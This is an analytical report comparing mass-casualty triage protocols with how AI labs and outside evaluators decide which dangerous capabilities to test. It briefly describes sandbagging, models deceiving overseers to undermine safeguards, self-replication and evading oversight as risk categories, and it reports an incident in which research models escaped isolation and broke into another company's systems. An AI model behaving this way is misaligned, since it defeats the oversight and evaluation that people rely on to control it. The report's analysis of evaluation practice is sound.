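# Allocating scarce AI evaluation capacity: lessons from mass-casualty triage

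## Triage, AI evaluation and the vocabulary of sorting errors

Triage is the sorting of cases by urgency when there is not enough capacity to deal with all of them at once. It is best known from emergency medicine, where ambulance crews and doctors decide whom to treat first after a bombing or a train crash. The people who test artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous abilities have a similar problem. A new model may carry many possible risks, a thorough test of even one can take skilled people weeks, and the release date is often close. Medical researchers have spent decades measuring how well triage works and what happens to the patients it misses. However, they do not agree on how to count a sorting error, so applying their work to AI evaluation requires some care with terms.

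### Mass-casualty triage

*Comparative Analysis of META and SALT Disaster Triage* (Tiyawat, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines a mass-casualty incident as one in which the medical needs of many patients exceed the available resources. The number of victims needed to meet this definition varies, because ten badly hurt people might overwhelm a rural hospital but not a large trauma centre. In such an incident, responders stop trying to give each patient the best care possible and instead try to do the best they can for the greatest number.

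Most triage systems sort people into five categories. The right-hand column below gives some of the criteria that Xu, Malik and colleagues (2023) used in *Triage in major incidents* to identify each category afterwards from hospital records.

| Category | Meaning at the scene | Example of how researchers recognise it later |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate (priority 1) | Needs life-saving treatment now | Surgery to the head, neck or torso within 4 hours of arrival, or a chest tube within 2 |
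| Delayed (priority 2) | Needs treatment but can wait | Fits none of the other categories |
| Minor or minimal (priority 3) | Small injuries, usually able to walk | Went home from the emergency department after, at most, simple care |
| Expectant (priority 4) | Alive, with injuries incompatible with life | Full-thickness burns to over 90% of the body in someone under 50 |
| Dead | No breathing or pulse | Arrest at first assessment that did not respond to simple measures such as repositioning the airway |

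In triage, casualties in the expectant category wait even though they are more badly injured than those in the immediate category, because an hour of a surgeon's time would probably save someone else instead.

The first sort, primary triage, happens at the scene with a short paper flow diagram. Secondary triage often follows in a safer place, where staff have more time and some equipment. Staff at both stages lack the facts in the right-hand column. A paramedic at the scene cannot know whether a surgeon will operate on a casualty within four hours, and has to guess from breathing, pulse and responsiveness. Researchers then judge the guess against the later and more reliable finding, called the reference standard. However, Tiyawat and colleagues count the lack of an accepted standard for the "correct" category among the obstacles to progress in the science.

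### What an AI evaluation is

An evaluation is a set of tasks that testers give a model to learn something about it. This is roughly the definition in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which comprises nine countries and the European Union. In the cheapest kind, software puts questions to the model and grades the answers. Agentic evaluations give the model tools and a long task to carry out. In red-team testing, people attack the model's safeguards. Human uplift studies compare how people perform on a task with and without the model's help.

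Evaluations also differ in what they measure. Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers and users intended. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that dangerous-capability evaluations test what a model could enable a particular actor, or the model itself, to accomplish. The result can depend heavily on the depth of the test. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on completing the multi-stage work. Testing whether people can write a protocol takes fewer resources, but it is only a proxy for the outcome that matters.

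From here on, a screen is a quick, cheap first test used to decide whether a risk gets more attention. A full evaluation is an in-depth test of one risk, with expert time, human trials where the question needs them, and good elicitation. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, and doing it poorly can make a capable model look harmless. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says current methods transfer poorly between models and tasks.

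Three kinds of organisation evaluate AI models. Labs test the models they develop and publish verdicts by risk area. Anthropic, for instance, judged that its Claude Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. Government institutes also test models, and the UK AI Security Institute had examined more than 30 by December 2025. Independent evaluators include Apollo Research and METR, which studies how far models can act on their own. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes a small, close-knit field in which people move between labs and the groups that check them; METR says it takes no funding from the leading labs.

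*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) observes that outside evaluations typically happen when a lab opts in or pays for them, and that labs largely decide what gets assessed, by whom, and what the public sees. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators with employee-like privileges, but disputes over publishing the evaluators' findings began almost immediately.

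### What evaluators run short of

Skilled AI evaluators are scarce, and demand for them is growing. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an audit team needs expertise matching the development team role for role. Kalkar and colleagues point out that nobody yet certifies AI evaluators and that there are no agreed criteria for doing so. An Illinois law will require large developers to undergo annual outside audits from 2028, and six companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The natural unit for this capacity is the evaluator-day, one day of one skilled evaluator's work.

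Access to the model is a separate constraint that more staff do not ease. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to a weaker model. Some testers also held back their private questions because Anthropic had started keeping prompts for 30 days. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that government testers did not get the model at all.

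In the UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability*, researchers varied how many tokens (the small chunks of text a model reads and writes) an AI agent could use on each task. They estimated the longest hacking tasks that the best models could finish 80% of the time, measuring length by how long a skilled human would take. The estimate was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. An evaluator with little computing power will therefore underestimate the risk.

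The last shortage is of time before release. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, gathered published figures with an AI model's help and spot-checked them. The UK institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, while METR got GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. Under the European Union's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take too long. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that short windows are convenient for the lab and still allow basic prompting and red-teaming. Longer windows let evaluators design and debug their tests, but they may cause delays, and the model may change in the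 meantime.

### Counting the errors

Suppose an explosion injures 100 people, of whom 20 are critical. Responders tag 30 people as urgent, and 15 of those 30 turn out to be critical.

| | Critical | Not critical | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tagged urgent | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Not tagged | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Prevalence is the share of all cases that are truly serious, here 20%. Sensitivity is the share of serious cases that the sorting rule flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Specificity is the share of non-serious cases that the rule does not flag, here 65 of 80, or 81%.

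Undertriage means ranking a serious case too low, and it happened to five people. A critically injured person had a 25% chance of being overlooked, and a person without a tag had a 7% chance of being critical. Overtriage means ranking a minor case too high, and it happened to 15 people. They made up 50% of those with an urgent tag and 19% of those who were not critical, so the rule raised a false alarm over 19% of minor injuries. All four percentages are correct, but they differ because each divides the errors by the size of a different group.

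The choice of denominator matters most when serious cases are rare. If the same rule is applied to 1,000 casualties, only 40 of them critical, it catches 30 of the 40 and wrongly tags 180 of the other 960. The rule performs as well as before, with undertriage still at 25% of the critical and overtriage still at 19% of the non-critical. But undertriage has dropped to about 1% of the 790 people without a tag, and overtriage has risen to 86% of the 210 people tagged.

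### Published rates and their denominators

Published studies use all four versions, and some report figures from the same data that seem to describe different hospitals. Linder, Holmberg and colleagues (2019), in *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation*, followed five Swedish hospitals as they changed their criteria for calling out a full trauma team. Under the old criteria, 50 severely injured patients did not get the full team. They made up 4.8% of the 1,037 patients who arrived without one and 53.8% of the 93 who were severely injured. Under the new criteria, the first figure rose to 7.1% and the second fell to 49.4%. Neither change was statistically significant, but a reader who saw only one of the figures would be misled about the direction. The first rose largely because the hospitals called out far fewer limited teams for lightly injured people, which shrank the denominator.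 The customary American ceiling of 5% undertriage also applies to this first figure.

Frykberg and Tepas (1988) reviewed 220 attacks in *Terrorist bombings. Lessons learned from Belfast to Beirut*. They also counted undertriage among the people whom responders did not send to hospital or evacuate, and printed a mean of ".05%". Seven in ten immediate survivors never entered hospital. With so many lightly hurt people in the denominator, even mediocre triage would produce a low rate.

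Definitions of overtriage vary in the same way. *The advanced machine learner XGBoost did not reduce prehospital trauma mistriage* and *Effect of under triage on early mortality after major pediatric trauma* both define it as the share of minor patients ranked too high. Xu and colleagues define it as the share of urgent rankings that were wrong. For the best existing sorting rule in their data, they report overtriage of 80.8% and specificity of 69.5%. Under the other definition, overtriage would be 30.5%.

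Xu and colleagues' version is more practical because it doesn't require a count of the patients with minor injuries who were treated without a trauma team. The hospital in *Efficacy of a two-tiered trauma team activation protocol* treated about 3,400 people a year with only minor injuries, hardly any of them candidates for a trauma team, and counting them properly was difficult. *Evaluation of a university hospital trauma team activation protocol* lists the number of such patients treated without a team as "unknown", but the researchers could still work out that 272 of 382 call-outs, or 71%, were for patients without severe injuries.

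One method in the Washington State Department of Health's *Undertriage Calculation Methods* (2021) uses yet another denominator, the patients who met the hospital's criteria for a trauma team. It measures the share of them who did not get one. This is a useful check on whether staff follow the criteria, but it leaves out serious cases that the criteria miss.

Triage error rates depend on the reference standard as well as the denominator. *Cribari, does it apply in real time?* examined 552 trauma-team activations at one hospital and found overtriage of 73% by an injury score alone, or 56% when the researchers also considered which treatments patients had needed. Tiyawat and colleagues found that one protocol identified 94.9% of immediate patients by one standard and 68.6% by another.

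From here on, undertriage means the share of serious cases that were not ranked urgent (1 minus sensitivity), and overtriage means the share of cases ranked urgent that were not serious (1 minus positive predictive value). *Calculating trauma triage precision* and Xu and colleagues use the same definitions. In *Evaluation of the trauma criteria from the Norwegian national trauma plan*, the criteria missed 44 of 384 severely injured patients, an undertriage of 11.5%. Of the 1,802 patients who met the criteria, 1,462 were not severely injured, an overtriage of 81.1%. The report gives the denominator for any rate calculated differently.

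Applying these definitions to AI risks is an inference from medicine, and the table's cell for missed serious cases is harder to fill in for AI. Trauma researchers can usually find the serious cases that the first sort missed, because badly injured people end up in hospital records. An AI risk that a screen wrongly passes over leaves no such record unless someone later gives it a full evaluation or it causes harm. Until then, an evaluator can calculate overtriage from the risks that got a full evaluation, but cannot calculate undertriage.

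## How labs and evaluators choose what to test today

The leading AI labs decide which risks to test for before there is a model to test. Each publishes a framework that names those risks and the level of ability at which the lab will act. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. A lab tests its major models for the risks on its list, but it may never test for a risk that is missing from the list, however capable its models become. Much of the triage therefore depends on the rules for adding a risk to the list.

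### OpenAI's five criteria

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks risks that meet five criteria. Tracking means measuring the relevant ability at each major release and preparing safeguards before a model acquires that ability.

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the AI's ability to the harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can find or build tests that closely follow the potential for harm.
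- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- Net new: nobody could cause the harm on that scale, or at that cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no access to the most advanced AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure would put it right.

In April 2025, OpenAI decided that three risks met all five of its criteria for tracking: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, where AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. A risk that fails any one criterion stays off the tracked list, even if it is extremely severe.

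Some of OpenAI's criteria resemble medical triage. Plausibility and severity are roughly what a paramedic wants to know about an injury, and the requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable is a crude measure of urgency. The measurability requirement differs from triage, because a paramedic who cannot get a blood pressure reading would not conclude that the casualty can wait. OpenAI has a practical reason for this requirement, since a test that does not track the real danger wastes evaluator-days and may give false reassurance. But the requirement can keep a risk off the list because the science of testing it is immature, regardless of how dangerous the risk is.

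Risks that fail a criterion but could still contribute to severe harm become what OpenAI calls Research Categories. There are five:

- nuclear and radiological weapons
- long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction
- autonomous replication and adaptation, where a model survives, copies itself and acquires resources
- sandbagging, where a model performs differently in a safety test than it would in real use
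- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving the people or the software that oversee it.

OpenAI promises to develop tests for these risks, work out how each could lead to harm, and review the findings periodically, but it does not promise to measure the risks at each release. Two of the five, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, would make the results for the tracked risks less trustworthy, so the lack of routine tests for them also weakens the evaluation of the tracked risks.

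Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a severe risk that OpenAI names but does not track. OpenAI's explanation is partly that a weapon needs fissile material and specialised equipment that a model cannot supply, and partly that nobody can fully study the subject without classified information. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework altogether in 2025 because it judged that the harms did not fit its definition of severe harm. It now deals with political manipulation through usage rules and misuse investigations.

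OpenAI ranks one risk above another by severity in two places. It puts research on nuclear threats ahead of research on radiological ones. It also puts biological tests ahead of chemical tests, and uses the biological results as the indicator for both. This saves effort, but a model much stronger in chemistry than in biology could pass.

### From cheap tests to deep ones at OpenAI

OpenAI has to choose which models to test as well as which risks to test for. Its framework covers every frontier model (the most capable kind) the company plans to release, and AI agents that substantially extend what AI can do, including major ones only staff will use. It also covers big changes to an existing model, such as letting customers train it further, and smaller updates if the model's abilities have risen unexpectedly.

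Each tracked risk has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can carry out the whole process using laboratory equipment, without human involvement.

OpenAI first screens a model with what it calls Scalable Evaluations, automated tests of proxies for the dangerous ability. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached the High or Critical level. OpenAI adopted this approach because it was releasing models more often and could not run slow tests on each one. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can decide that the model has reached one of those levels, decide that it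 has not, or ask for a "deep dive". Deep dives are full evaluations that may include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies and tests by outside organisations.

The group has a good deal of discretion over when to run a full evaluation, because no fixed score triggers one. It may recommend no further action if a model stays below the indicative thresholds, or accept the result and move on to safeguards if the model goes above them. It runs the full evaluation when it wants more evidence.

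OpenAI says it wants tests with high precision and high recall. Recall is another word for sensitivity, and precision is the share of alarms that turn out to be right, so OpenAI in effect wants both low undertriage and low overtriage. The framework sets no target for either. A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, says that some of the company's tests can help rule out that a model has reached a new threshold but cannot establish that it has. Such tests are useful for clearing models quickly, provided that somebody follows up on the models they don't clear.

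### What OpenAI changed in 2026

OpenAI first made serious use of its cybersecurity threshold in August 2026. On 7 August, after a few days of internal evaluations and some expert assessments, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a forthcoming model. OpenAI then gathered more evidence and ran further evaluations. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* designated Astra as Critical, the first OpenAI model at that level. Moving from suspicion to designation took 25 days for one risk in one model that already had the company's full attention.

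Between those two dates, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that the company was still working on a framework to codify the new practices at the end of September. The five criteria from 2025 therefore predate much of OpenAI's current practice, but the company still uses the thresholds that came with them.

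OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, is the fullest account of the newer practice. It covers the safeguards at each stage of a model's life in much more detail than how a risk gets onto the list. A Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three stages: research in a sealed environment, everyday use by OpenAI's staff, and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

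The main change for anyone allocating evaluators is that serious testing now starts earlier. Before staff can use a model outside the sealed environment, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily people and software can monitor it. 日本時事新聞 describes two kinds of test. One checks for particular failures, such as bypassing safety or security restrictions. The other replays records of real programming work inside the company and measures how the model tends to behave. More evaluations follow before public release, and third parties also test the most capable models.

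Slipping past restrictions is very close to "undermining safeguards", which the 2025 framework named but did not track. A risk on the secondary list is therefore now part of routine testing, apparently without having gone through the five criteria. OpenAI tightened its requirements after its research models escaped their isolation in July and broke into another company's systems, so the change seems to have been prompted by an incident rather than by the periodic reviews intended for that purpose.

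It is less clear who inside OpenAI does this work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026 (covered in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force in its current version since 8 July, has no list of admission criteria like OpenAI's. It starts from four thresholds:

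- AI that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use known chemical or biological weapons
- AI that can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new ones
- AI that people rely on heavily, with access to sensitive systems, and with enough capacity for independent action and subterfuge that it could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe
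- AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate the research of large, top-tier teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security.

Anthropic's verdict on Claude Fable 5.1 follows the two weapons thresholds almost word for word. Cyberattacks have no threshold of their own.

The research threshold could apply to energy, robotics or weapons development, but for now Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research. Its first reason is that AI research suits the strengths of current models and is easier to assess than other fields. Its second is that faster AI progress could by itself bring on all the other threats very quickly. The second reason would justify putting AI research first even if it were hard to test. Ease of assessment is the same criterion as OpenAI's measurability and has the same weakness. If models became dangerous in weapons research first,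 these evaluations would not test for it.

Anthropic will treat a model as over this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It will also do so if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, so that two years' worth of progress happens in one. If a normal year multiplied the effective resources behind a model by 9, a year at double speed would multiply them by 81. The evidence for such a speedup is the company's own rate of progress, which no question-and-answer test can measure and an outside evaluator can't check without access to internal records.

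Anthropic says that AI is moving too fast to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It asks for a strong argument that the model is safe rather than prescribing a sequence of quick and in-depth tests, and it accepts that developers may differ widely on what makes a good argument. GovAI thinks it is better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow in practice. That is a fair defence of the policy as a whole, but the policy leaves the most important triage decision, when a quick look should become a full evaluation, to case-by-case judgement.

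The policy does add a useful disclosure requirement. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all of its publicly available models and some internal ones. Each report must state the criteria Anthropic used to decide which catastrophic risks to assess. OpenAI also publishes its criteria, but Anthropic must restate its own regularly alongside the results, so readers can compare the criteria with the results.

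### Google's early warnings

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), last updated on 17 April, also covers the models of its AI lab, Google DeepMind. Google starts with a wide range of possible risks, drawn from its own lists, its experts and outside research, and looks for those that could be significant or severe. It has chosen four areas where early research suggests such risks are most likely to arise: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and a combined area for AI research and misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. Google considers both likelihood and severity but has no explicit tests like OpenAI's five, so an outsider would find it hard to tell why a given risk was left out.

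For each area, Google identifies the main paths to severe harm and sets a Critical Capability Level, the minimum abilities a model would need to follow one of them. The April version added a lower level, the Tracked Capability Level, for risks that are significant but not severe. Only weapons and the combined area currently have one. A model reaches the tracked level for misalignment when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The tracked level is a little like the delayed category in a mass-casualty incident, since a risk can get some attention without qualifying as an emergency.

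Google's central tests are "early warning evaluations", and each critical level has an "alert threshold" below it. Google does not repeat the full assessment continuously, so the threshold must be low enough that a model triggers the alert while it is still safe and that a more capable version won't cross the critical level before the next assessment.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 and scores rise by 10 points between assessments. An alert threshold of 75 would be too high, because a model could score 74 without triggering an alert and its successor could score 84. The threshold would have to be 70 or lower, or 60 or lower if scores rose by 20 points between assessments. Google says it may run the evaluations more often or move the alert thresholds if progress becomes too fast for the existing margin.

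When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google examines how close it is to the critical level, with help from outside experts if needed, and draws up a response. If the model is far from danger, the response may include changing the threshold. This is a sensible way to deal with false alarms, but it doesn't address the opposite error, because a model that wrongly stays below the threshold triggers no such review.

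Of the three labs, Google describes in the most detail how it sorts models for testing. It runs its full critical capability assessment on each new frontier model before the model's first release. For later versions, staff look at easily checked signs, such as a model's size, origin and scores on general benchmarks, and may add lighter versions of the early warning evaluations. Google runs another full assessment only if the model has meaningful new abilities that could undermine the earlier case for accepting its risks. It may also skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as giving a model to a few trusted testers.

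### Where the lists disagree

The table compares the main lists of the three companies. For OpenAI it uses the Preparedness Framework.

| Risk | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Two thresholds | Critical and tracked levels |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Named, not tracked | No separate threshold | Included with other weapons |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | No separate threshold | Critical level |
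| Manipulation | Left out | No separate threshold | Critical level, exploratory |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | Threshold | Two critical levels |
| Misaligned or uncontrolled AI | Parts named, not tracked | Threshold | Tracked level |

The companies agree on biological and chemical weapons and on automated AI research. Every other risk on one company's main list is either missing from another's list or given a lower status there. These differences are not necessarily errors, because the companies define severe harm differently and Anthropic says its policy covers only the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. A company may also test for risks that its framework doesn't require it to test for. But if three hospitals sorted similar casualties this differently, someone would need to check which was right, and there is no agreed reference standard for doing that with AI risks.

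Whether a risk such as manipulation makes a lab's list depends heavily on the lab's criteria. Manipulation's harms tend to build up slowly, so it is less likely to meet OpenAI's requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Google also notes that the harm would be slower, but it keeps manipulation on its list and treats the slower harm as a reason for less costly security.

Law is making the labs' lists of risks more similar. The European Union's code of practice requires every company that signs it to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet this code and a Californian law, and it covers the same four risks. It also sets a much lower threshold for harm than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.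 It includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework requires thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Yet a risk on a legal list may still go untested. OpenAI defines three tiers of ability each for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, although it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It defines none for manipulation, so no score would send that risk for a full evaluation. OpenAI says its approach to manipulation is at an early stage, and that monitoring after release may deal with the problem better than evaluations before it. This may well be true of influence campaigns, which depend on what many users do over time.

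### What outside evaluators get to test

Outside evaluators mostly choose from what the labs offer them. OpenAI works with third parties if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and suitable testers are available. Google may involve outside organisations where it considers this appropriate. Under both policies, outsiders typically see the cases that the lab has already ranked high. Similarly, a surgeon who examines only casualties tagged as urgent will find plenty of overtriage but very little undertriage, because the people whom the paramedics missed are not in that group.

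The EU code goes further by requiring independent outside evaluations for each risk that a signatory must assess, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed. The drafters evidently also expected a shortage of evaluators, because the second exception is for a company that searches early and still cannot find qualified ones. That company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

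Anthropic's main commitment is to outside review of its Risk Reports rather than outside testing. Reviewers read a private version of the report with few or no redactions and comment publicly on its reasoning. Anthropic requires this only when a report covers a model over the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request a review. Reviewers have 30 days to comment, far longer than the UK AI Security Institute had to test Claude Opus 4.6. They can find weak reasoning and missing threat models by reading the report closely, but they cannot discover an ability that nobody tested for.

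A newer arrangement puts evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations assessing alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, publication and how the parties agree the scope of the work. Being on site should improve evaluators' access, and it might let them look at risks that the lab ranked low, if the agreed scope allows it.

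METR's recent work came about in different ways. It tested GPT-5 before release because OpenAI gave it access, it carried out an investigation in response to the July break-in, and it is now one of the embedded assessors in a pilot scheme. All three took up some of METR's time, but none came from a comparison of all the risks it could have worked on instead.

### Demand for evaluators and the auditor deadline

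Demand will grow under the White House accord, because six companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The content of those audits is still uncertain, so this estimate is rough. If each company had one model tested for the four risks in the EU code, and each risk took one team the code's 20 business days, the testing would take 80 team-days per model, or 480 in total. A single team working 220 days a year would need more than two years. Several teams could share the work, but the labs release new models every few months, and the same teams also do other research.

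Independence rules further shrink the pool of reviewers. Anthropic wants reviewers with significant experience of testing for dangerous abilities, no financial interest in the company, and no close personal ties to anyone there. Their revenue and reputation should not depend entirely on Anthropic "and similar companies". These conditions are reasonable because an auditor who needs the next contract has a motive to be lenient. But much of the relevant experience comes from working at the labs or for them. Anthropic says there are no well-established organisations or procedures for this kind of review.

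Even when software does most of the monitoring, covering everything takes enough computing power to make a lab think about what to leave out. Before the July break-in, OpenAI concentrated its automated monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous. It later decided that this had left too much uncovered, and extended the monitoring to all training and evaluations that involve tools for models above a certain ability level. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, though the figure varies widely.

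### Published rules and missing error rates

Outsiders can now read a good deal about how labs choose what to test. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies. All 12 cover who is accountable and how the company will update its policy. Nine also cover how often the company will run evaluations; those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA do not. The comparison records whether a policy contains an element, so a vague commitment counts the same as a precise one. It does not grade how well a policy prioritizes severe and probable risks.

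The three large labs publish mostly rules for deciding which risks belong on their lists and, sometimes, what score should cause concern. These rules don't determine which of two listed risks should get the last 20 evaluator-days before a release. OpenAI's preference for biological over chemical tests and Anthropic's decision to begin with AI research come closest, but each applies to a single choice. A hospital with similar rules would know which injuries count as serious, but would have no rule for choosing between two seriously injured patients when only one operating theatre was free.

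None of the three frameworks gives an error rate for its choices. A lab could already calculate its overtriage rate from its own records. OpenAI's framework mentions periodic deep dives to validate its automated tests, and these could be used to estimate undertriage if they included models that the screens had passed. But if the Safety Advisory Group asks for deep dives mainly when a result looks worrying, they will mostly examine the models least likely to reveal what the screens have missed.

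## How mass-casualty protocols sort people, and how well they do it

Unlike the labs' frameworks, mass-casualty protocols have published error rates. Researchers have applied the protocols to hospital records, run exercises with actors and occasionally followed up victims of real disasters. The error rates vary widely, even for a single protocol, and much of the variation comes from how researchers ran the tests.

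### START and CareFlight

START, short for Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment, dates from the 1980s and is the unofficial standard in the United States. A responder asks up to five questions about each casualty:

1. Can the person walk? Anyone who can is minor.
2. Is the person breathing? If not, the responder makes one attempt to open the airway by repositioning it. Someone who still doesn't breathe gets the tag for the dead, and someone who starts to breathe is immediate.
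3. Is the breathing faster than 30 breaths a minute? If so, the person is immediate.
4. Does colour return slowly after the responder presses on a fingertip? This "capillary refill" test is a rough check of circulation, and a slow result makes the person immediate.
5. Can the person follow a simple command? If not, the person is immediate.

Anyone left after the fifth question is classed as delayed. *Mass Casualty Triage* (Lerner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2008) notes that the fingertip test is impossible in the dark and can mislead when the victim is cold, and a modified version of START has the responder feel for a pulse at the wrist instead. *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents* (Bazyar, Farrokhi and colleagues, 2022) reports that START takes about 30 to 60 seconds per person. CareFlight, an Australian protocol, takes about 15 seconds. It leaves out the breathing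 rate and checks whether the person can walk, follows commands, has a wrist pulse and is breathing at all.

### SALT

An American committee that included Lerner and colleagues reviewed nine existing systems and decided that none had enough evidence behind it to become a national guideline. The committee combined parts of most of them into SALT (sort, assess, lifesaving interventions, and treatment and/or transport).

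A SALT responder first shouts for anyone who can walk to go to a particular place and for anyone who can't to wave. The responder then goes to the people who neither wave nor move purposefully and to those who are obviously bleeding heavily. People who waved come next, and people who walked come last. SALT uses walking only to set the order of assessment, not to assign a category as START does, because critics had noted that some people who can walk still have serious injuries.

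The responder gives each casualty any quick life-saving treatment and then chooses a category. Anyone who still isn't breathing is classed as dead. For everyone else, the responder checks whether the person follows commands, has a wrist pulse, is breathing without distress and has no uncontrolled bleeding. If all four are true, the responder judges whether the injuries are minor enough for the minimal category, and otherwise chooses delayed. If any is false, the responder judges whether the person is likely to survive with the resources available, and chooses immediate if so and expectant if not.

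SALT therefore requires two judgements that START does not. The second is particularly hard, since someone with the same injury might be tagged immediate with 16 ambulances at the scene and expectant with four. Lerner and colleagues let an inexperienced responder tag such people as immediate until someone more senior can look at them.

### The two British tools

In 2023 the UK began replacing its older protocols with two tools. Ten Second Triage is for any emergency worker, including police officers and firefighters, and requires at least an hour of training. The NHS Major Incident Triage Tool (MITT) is for health staff. The table gives the questions in order, following NHS England's *Ten Second Triage tool* and *NHS Major Incident Triage Tool (MITT)* (2023).

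| Step | Ten Second Triage | MITT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Walking? Yes: priority 3 | Catastrophic bleeding? Yes: treat, priority 1 |
| 2 | Severe bleeding? Yes: treat, priority 1 | Walking? Yes: priority 3 |
| 3 | Talking? No: go to step 5 | Breathing once the airway is open? No: dead |
| 4 | Penetrating wound to the torso? Yes: priority 1. No: priority 2 | Responds to voice? No: recovery position, priority 1 |
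| 5 | Breathing once the airway is open? Yes: recovery position, priority 1. No: "not breathing" | Aged over 2? No: priority 1 |
| 6 | | 12 to 23 breaths a minute? No: priority 1 |
| 7 | | Heart rate of 100 or more? Yes: priority 1. No: priority 2 |

Responders using Ten Second Triage look for wounds and don't count breaths or heartbeats. The protocol's definition of "torso" includes the neck, armpits, groin and buttocks. The training notes, *Ten Second Triage (TST)* (2023), from the National Ambulance Resilience Unit (NARU), which supports England's ambulance services, allow a few exceptions to the triage diagram. A responder who sees a walking casualty bleeding from a chest wound should sit that person down and treat them as unable to walk. Children under 2 are always priority 1.

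According to the notes, the tool has no category for the dead because nobody can tell in ten seconds whether a person who has stopped breathing is beyond help. The responder puts a silver band on the person to record only that they aren't breathing, and a clinician decides later whether they are dead. Responders should also sort people again roughly every 15 minutes, or if their condition changes.

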